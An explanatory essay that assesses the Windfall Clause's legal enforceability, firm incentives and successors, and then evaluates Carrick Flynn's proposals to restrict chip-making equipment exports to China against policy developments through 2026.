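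A law student's post on the EA Forum, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, identifies a similar weakness in English law. If a firm sells its technology to an outsider who acts in good faith, a court will not force it to break that sale, so the distributor can only claim damages. English courts award damages only for losses that seemed "not unlikely" when the parties signed, and ignore "remote speculation", which is how a sceptical judge could see the windfall. The firm would then usually do better by breaking the contract, because it would replace a certain payment of, say, 10% of its profits with some chance of having to pay that much or less, plus legal fees.

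Under the Delaware argument, directors can defend signing because a windfall is so improbable, but this criticism implies that the same improbability makes the promise worth little in court if the firm breaks it early. The student suggests several repairs: a panel of experts chosen in advance to set the damages, some service from the distributor in return for the promise, and payment in a special class of shares, which courts are more willing to order a firm to hand over. A clause declaring that the windfall was never remote would probably fail because a court would see it as a penalty. The analysis covers only England and Wales, though the rules are broadly similar in other common law countries.

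In a 2020 critique, published on the EA Forum as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike imagined a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion. He argued that it would be rational for the firm to spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the Clause for one year. Whoever drafted the contract might have had $10 million, so the firm could outspend them a million to one. The most lopsided case he found was McDonald's libel suit against two activists who represented themselves, where the ratio was below a thousand to one.

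Leike admits that he made up his numbers, and $10 trillion is too high for the illustrative Function. In the 2060 economy, a firm with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that on avoiding payment. That is still about 170,000 times the drafting budget. A commenter replied that extra lawyers eventually stop helping. That seems right about arguing in court, but less so about finding loopholes, since the firm needs only one.

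O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a firm this rich might also bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributor an ownership stake, having the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and letting the distributor use any AI system that would help the firm in court, but they do not claim that these measures would be enough.

### Would the right firms sign?

Firms with a real chance of a windfall have the most to lose by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such firms would probably face heavy taxes or seizure without the Clause, and that the gains in reputation come years before the costs. But they also say that a firm should be less willing to sign the more likely it is to reach windfall profits soon. They mean this to reassure firms that signing would not look like a boast, but it also implies that the Clause would tend to attract the firms least likely to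 owe anything.

Signing could also make a firm less attractive to investors. In the comments under O'Keefe's summary, *FHI Report*, a former equity analyst gave the example of a project that returns 20% before tax. A 25% corporate tax and a 50% windfall payment would leave only 5%, too little for most investors. The 50% rate is the Function's highest and applies only to profits above 10% of GWP; at the 20% rate, the return would be 11%. O'Keefe agreed that the Clause would discourage some innovation but thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

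The report's solution was to pay the distributor in shares and let new investors' claims come first. The analyst showed that a start-up could easily abuse this rule by signing, raising most of its money through new shares outside the Clause, and buying back the old ones until almost nothing was left for the distributor. O'Keefe replied that later advice favoured issuing special low-ranking shares at signing and holding them in trust.

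Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more optimistic about firms' incentives. In their game-theory model, firms race to build transformative AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance of avoiding a disaster if that firm wins. Safety work slows a firm down, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. "Enmity", e, measures how bad it is for a firm when a rival wins, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the firms know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses safety Δ/e, up to 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

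Now suppose that the winner must donate a share τ of the prize. Everyone gets some satisfaction from the donation, and d measures how far it falls short of winning the money outright, on the same scale as enmity. Losing then matters less, and the effective enmity becomes

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If the winner donates half and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The winner gives up part of the prize but is much more likely to survive to enjoy the rest, so its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65.

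Bova and colleagues also consider firms that sign before they know who is ahead. In their standard case of two firms, the chance of disaster is about 23% without a clause. A pledge to donate the whole prize removes that risk, and both firms gain as long as d is no more than about 0.4. The incentive to join grows with the number of competitors and the enmity between them. The incentive is often stronger once the firms know their positions, although a leader that would have been fully safe anyway has nothing to gain.

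These results support a much stronger clause than the one in the report. In the 2060 example the firm gives away about 10% of its profit, and a pledge of that size would raise safety in the case above only from 0.40 to 0.43. The model also assumes that the contract takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking disaster. Bova and colleagues call the promise credible because firms would seldom want to leave during the race. But once a firm has won safely, it would be better off keeping the money, and only a court could stop it.

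### Would a tax be better?

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax has advantages. A democratic government has a better claim to decide how to spend the money, and it can make firms pay. They prefer the Clause in some circumstances because they doubt governments would agree on a global tax, and a national tax would mostly benefit the winning firm's country. O'Keefe added on the forum that a campaign has to persuade only a few companies, and that company policy is easier to make permanent than law. The Clause would not stop a government from also taxing the windfall, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent body could release a firm from its promise if a fair global tax replaced it.

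The Clause also shares money but not control of the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of control to others. They write that they are "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted", but they thought it promising enough to investigate further. They hoped that even a decision to reject it would come out of a useful public debate.

### What has become of the idea

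No firm appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. The closest precedent among AI companies was the "capped-profit" structure OpenAI adopted in 2019. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, giving investors ordinary shares with no limit on returns and the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter.

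The end of OpenAI's profit cap supports the worry about investors, since the company needs extraordinary amounts of capital. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts for computing power at $730.4 billion. The cap lasted six years and disappeared before any windfall, which also counts against O'Keefe's belief that company policy is easy to make permanent. The Clause is meant to be harder to undo, because the distributor could sue to enforce its contract.

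AI companies are now making other offers. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and OpenAI was exploring ways to share profits, according to Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*. O'Keefe and colleagues had listed payment in shares as a possible variant. Leaving tax aside, a 5% stake is worth more than the illustrative Function would pay until a firm's profits reach about 1.3% of GWP, and less after that. The stake is therefore more generous than the Function in most plausible futures, though not in the extreme case that the Clause was written for. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that both companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. O'Keefe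 and colleagues hoped in 2020 that the first of these, a political motive, would lead firms to sign the Clause.

Politicians are proposing to make AI companies share their wealth by law. *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 for a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock. The stock would go into a public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. A 5% annual dividend would initially give everyone in the United States about $1,000, and an independent commission could block company decisions that hurt the public (McNeal, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, 2026). The bill would share control as well as money, but only among Americans. O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that a government taking shares would meet fierce political opposition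 and perhaps a constitutional claim for compensation.

Another American bill comes closer to the Clause's conditional design, but its trigger is mass unemployment instead of profit. It would tax AI tokens, the units of text that models process, and spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. All three proposals are national, so they don't settle how people in countries without a leading AI company would get a share, which was the problem O'Keefe and colleagues cared about most.

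The founders of the Windfall Trust set out to build the missing distributor. They planned a set of legal entities that could receive money under the Clause and provide basic support worldwide, according to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*. They considered several forms, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf (an Islamic perpetual endowment). The Trust now describes itself, in Deric Cheng's newsletter, as a nonprofit "guiding society through the AI economic transition". Its chief executive, Adrian Brown, helps governments prepare for disruption to jobs and public finances, and the Trust has published an atlas of policies that includes worker retraining and giving citizens a share of capital.

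## Export controls: why Flynn would restrict chip-making machines first

At CSET, Flynn worked on which technologies to withhold from other countries, chiefly China. In November 2018, the US Commerce Department asked for public comment on a list of emerging technologies that included AI, after a law passed that year directed it to consider export controls on such technologies. The department had to weigh how far other countries had already developed a technology, how controls would affect American work on it, and whether controls would stop it from spreading.

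In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) considered software, algorithms, data, chips and chip-making machines, and concluded that the government should concentrate on the machines.

### Software and data

Flynn compares general-purpose AI software, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, to a machine shop where engineers make specialised tools. Companies benefit from giving this software away. Outside developers improve the code for free, new employees arrive already knowing it, and Google can sell access to chips designed for TensorFlow. Export controls would therefore have to contain software that anyone can download and that its owners want everyone to use. Flynn takes the same view of untrained algorithms, many of them decades old, and of most datasets.

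He also thought such controls would hurt American research. Under US law, a company "exports" controlled technical data if it shows the data to a foreigner in the country, so broad controls could shut foreign researchers out of American projects. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. The controls would also do damage politically, because relations between AI researchers and the government were already poor. Researchers had protested in 2019 when OpenAI withheld a language model for fear of misuse.

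Flynn found that existing rules already covered application-specific software and militarily sensitive data. The government could extend its end-use and end-user controls, which depend on what a product is for or who receives it. Sellers would have a reason to cooperate, since a company that charges thousands of dollars per user doesn't want copies of its software to spread. He admitted that enforcement would still be difficult.

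### Machines before chips

Making AI chips takes extremely complex equipment, and almost all of it came from the United States and friendly countries. American firms had 47% of the world market, Japanese firms 30% and Dutch firms 17%, according to the 2016 government report that Flynn used. The hardest machines to copy were those for photolithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. A single Dutch firm, ASML, made a few dozen of the most advanced ones a year, at $116 million each, and couldn't keep up with orders. Flynn argued that such large and rare machines would be hard to smuggle or steal.

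Flynn noted that governments' existing controls on this equipment had not led China to make much of its own. But that experience was a poor guide to what strict controls would do, because officials usually granted licences for machines a generation or two behind the best, so Chinese firms had little reason to build their own.

Flynn opposed broad controls on chips until chip-making machines were under stricter control, and would allow only narrow end-use and end-user controls before then. He expected that imposing broad chip controls too early would lead to import substitution, in which China would replace foreign chips with its own and stop depending on foreign suppliers.

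His evidence was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. By his account, export controls stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors for it in 2016, and China used its own SW26010 processors instead. Less than a year and a half later, the TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world, a title it held for two years. Chinese industry gained technical experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned.

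The TaihuLight case is weaker than it looks. Flynn's source for the Intel block dates from April 2015, not 2016. Most accounts of that block concern another Chinese supercomputer, Tianhe-2, so it may not explain why TaihuLight had Chinese processors. Flynn says in an endnote that he doesn't know who manufactured them. One source named SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, which bought much of its equipment from the United States. If SMIC made them, equipment controls might have prevented the substitution. Otherwise, the case may have no bearing on equipment controls. Either way, making about 41,000 processors for one state-funded computer is much easier than supplying a commercial market.

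### What the paper with Khan adds

Flynn and his CSET colleague Saif Khan developed the argument two months later in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020). They explain that a country that makes its own advanced chips can put them in any weapon or surveillance system it likes, while a country that imports them has to accept the sellers' conditions. They therefore recommend that democracies keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use but refuse to supply its military and surveillance agencies. Continued sales are essential to the plan because they reduce demand for Chinese substitutes.

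Khan and Flynn don't resolve a tension in this plan. The Chinese government can see that the supply is conditional, and every refusal gives it another reason to pay for a domestic industry, even an inefficient one.

The United States could not do this alone, because China could turn to Japanese or Dutch suppliers for some of the equipment. Khan and Flynn wanted all three governments to deny export licences by default for photolithography machines that can make transistors of 45 nanometres (nm) or smaller, and for other specialised tools. They suggested joint research to make up for lost sales. Taiwan and South Korea, where most advanced chips come from, would then help set the conditions on chip exports.

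Chips at 45 nm had been in mass production since 2007, so the proposed threshold went far beyond the chips needed for advanced AI.

China planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years. Between 2014 and 2018, SMIC's subsidies exceeded 40% of its revenue, compared with roughly 1% to 3% for Intel, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. Even so, SMIC was half a decade behind the leaders and had relied on imported machines, engineers hired from Taiwan and stolen intellectual property. Very little of the state money had gone to Chinese equipment makers, and Khan and Flynn called the prospects for a fully domestic equipment industry "bleak".

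They estimated that their controls could cut Chinese firms' share of world chip-making capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. Measured in transistors rather than silicon wafers, which gives more weight to advanced chips, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. For these estimates, they removed all Chinese capacity at 45 nm or below and assumed that nothing would replace it. Their precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that halted production after the United States restricted exports to it in 2018 and foreign suppliers withdrew their support staff.

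### What governments did

The first major equipment restriction came before either paper, when the Dutch government decided not to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the most advanced kind, to China. Khan and Flynn cite a January 2020 Reuters report that the Trump administration had pressed the Dutch hard to cancel the sale.

In October 2022 the United States restricted advanced AI chips and chip manufacturing equipment together. Flynn had wanted the equipment controls first, and although the rules resemble his advice, that doesn't show officials were following it. A year later the Commerce Department added more types of equipment and required licences for 21 more countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment in 2023. The Netherlands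 introduced controls on ASML's advanced machines the same year and has tightened them several times since, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

Policy on chips has been much less steady. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits. It reversed the decision a few months later, and in December said it would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, according to Lawfare. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such chips and began reviewing applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The conditions in the Federal Register include non-military use, independent testing of every shipment, and checks on who might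 use the chips remotely.

This is close to Flynn's 2020 advice to keep selling chips with conditions on their use. But according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

The government has also tried to close routes through other countries. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that they need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as they have since 2023 (Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes the guidance). But Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them, by connecting remotely to data centres abroad.

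Congress may soon go further. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding tougher chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.
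- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chip-making machines, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

None of them was law by early December.

### Did the equipment controls work?

The controls have worked best in lithography. China cannot make or obtain the EUV machines needed to make the most advanced chips, as Euronext's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* notes. A Chinese prototype generates EUV light but had not printed a chip by summer 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* gives 2028 as the government's target for making chips with it and 2030 as the more realistic date.

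However, China has begun to make immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the next most advanced type. The state-owned Shanghai company that makes them planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. ASML supplies about 130 a year. The Chinese machines still need testing. Tom's Hardware reports that many of their critical parts come from Japan, so further controls could interrupt production.

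For other equipment, the controls did lead Chinese chipmakers to replace imports with Chinese tools. Chinese suppliers' share of Chinese chipmakers' equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years to 2025, though it was only 18% in lithography. According to CSET, their share of the world market for etching and cleaning tools rose from under 3% in 2019 to almost 9% in 2024, and their share for deposition tools, which coat silicon with thin layers, rose from 2% to 7%. CSET's analysts think the controls "almost certainly" contributed by sending customers to Chinese suppliers. China had wanted its own equipment industry long before 2022, so it would probably have made some of these gains anyway.

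These figures weaken Flynn's reason for treating chips and machines so differently. He warned that chip controls would prompt substitution but gave little attention to whether strict equipment controls would do the same. His case now rests mainly on lithography, where substitution has been slowest.

That bottleneck still matters a great deal. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 6 million. Each will have about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's best, so Huawei's chips will provide roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power in total. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, partly because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the machines needed to pack transistors more densely. Memory is another constraint. AI chips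 need high-bandwidth memory to move data quickly, and no Chinese company yet makes it in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*.

Chinese AI chips are nonetheless displacing Nvidia's in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, attributes this to geopolitics and Beijing's push for self-reliance. Flynn's warning about substitution was therefore right about who would supply the Chinese market, though the substitutes are much worse.

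The delay in restricting equipment helped China. SMIC makes its advanced chips on ASML machines it already owns, using repeated exposures to print smaller features than the machines can print in one pass. China bought a record $49.5 billion of chip-making equipment in 2024, two years after the US controls began. The collapse in capacity that Khan and Flynn projected has not happened, but no government adopted controls as broad as those they proposed. They also assumed Chinese firms couldn't maintain foreign machines for long without the manufacturers' help. Chinese factories now use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, and the MATCH Act's limits on servicing would test how long they can do so.

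The best Chinese AI models are only some months behind the American leaders, a much smaller gap than the one in chips. This doesn't show that hardware controls are useless, because Chinese developers have had access to foreign hardware. They prefer to train on Western chips when they can, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. One way to use Western chips is through remote access to overseas data centres.

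Smuggling is another source of chips for China. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that he believed computers containing its chips were reaching China illegally. In June, Feith (2026) had told the same Senate committee that recent news suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. Flynn's comparison holds up well here, because 130 large machines a year are much easier to track than six million chips.

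### When a trained model can do almost anything

Flynn assumed in 2020 that each trained AI system could "only serve a single, narrow purpose". On that assumption, it made sense to control a surveillance program but not the software used to build it. Today's leading models are also trained systems, but the same model can write advertisements, find flaws in software or help plan a military operation, so nobody can classify it by its purpose.

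This also weakens end-use controls on chips. A Chinese company can honestly promise to train a commercial model on imported chips, and the army can use the finished model later. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore argues that the controls are meant to limit the computing power available for advanced AI, rather than chips as such. On that view, selling China powerful chips for peaceful use defeats the purpose of the controls, but Khan and Flynn's plan included such sales.

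In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the models directly. Its rule restricted exports of closed model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and its developer keeps private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). That May, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Flynn's point about incentives still applies, because a company that sells access to a secret model has good reason to guard it. But export controls can't do much about weights that anyone can download.

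### Lost sales, retaliation and rivalry

Khan and Flynn expected equipment makers to lose little revenue in the long run. They reasoned that the world would need the same number of chips wherever they were made, so equipment makers would make up lost Chinese sales in other countries. ASML's figures fit this so far. China's share of its system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 20% in 2026, yet the company raised its revenue forecast to between €43 billion and €45 billion. This is weak evidence, however, because the AI boom would raise equipment sales anyway. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, still expects to lose $600 million to $710 million of Chinese revenue this financial year.

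Khan and Flynn also expected foreign firms to benefit from a weaker Chinese equipment industry. That industry has instead grown stronger, and its largest company, Naura, is now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip-making equipment. ASML argues that a blockade would speed up its growth further, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but the growth of Chinese toolmakers since 2022 supports its argument. The best counterargument is that these companies have advanced least in lithography, where replacing imports matters most.

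The allies also object to the MATCH Act, under which the United States would restrict Dutch and Japanese firms if their governments refused to act. Khan and Flynn had instead proposed to win the allies' cooperation partly by sharing research. The Dutch trade minister said in November that the bill went "way too far" and that his government would ask Washington not to enforce it. This kind of dispute could damage the cooperation that equipment controls depend on.

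Neither of Flynn's papers discusses retaliation. China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023, and of several rare earths in 2025. It has also condemned the current bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Democracies depend on China for some materials much as China depends on them for lithography, so each has leverage over the other.

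The controls are also hard to reconcile with Flynn's 2017 advice to avoid arms races, because they have given China a strong reason to race for independence in chips. Flynn wrote in 2020 that it would be dangerous for democracies to lose their lead in AI, and that Chinese dependence would support global stability. A large lead could give American developers time to be careful, but Flynn didn't propose that they use it that way.
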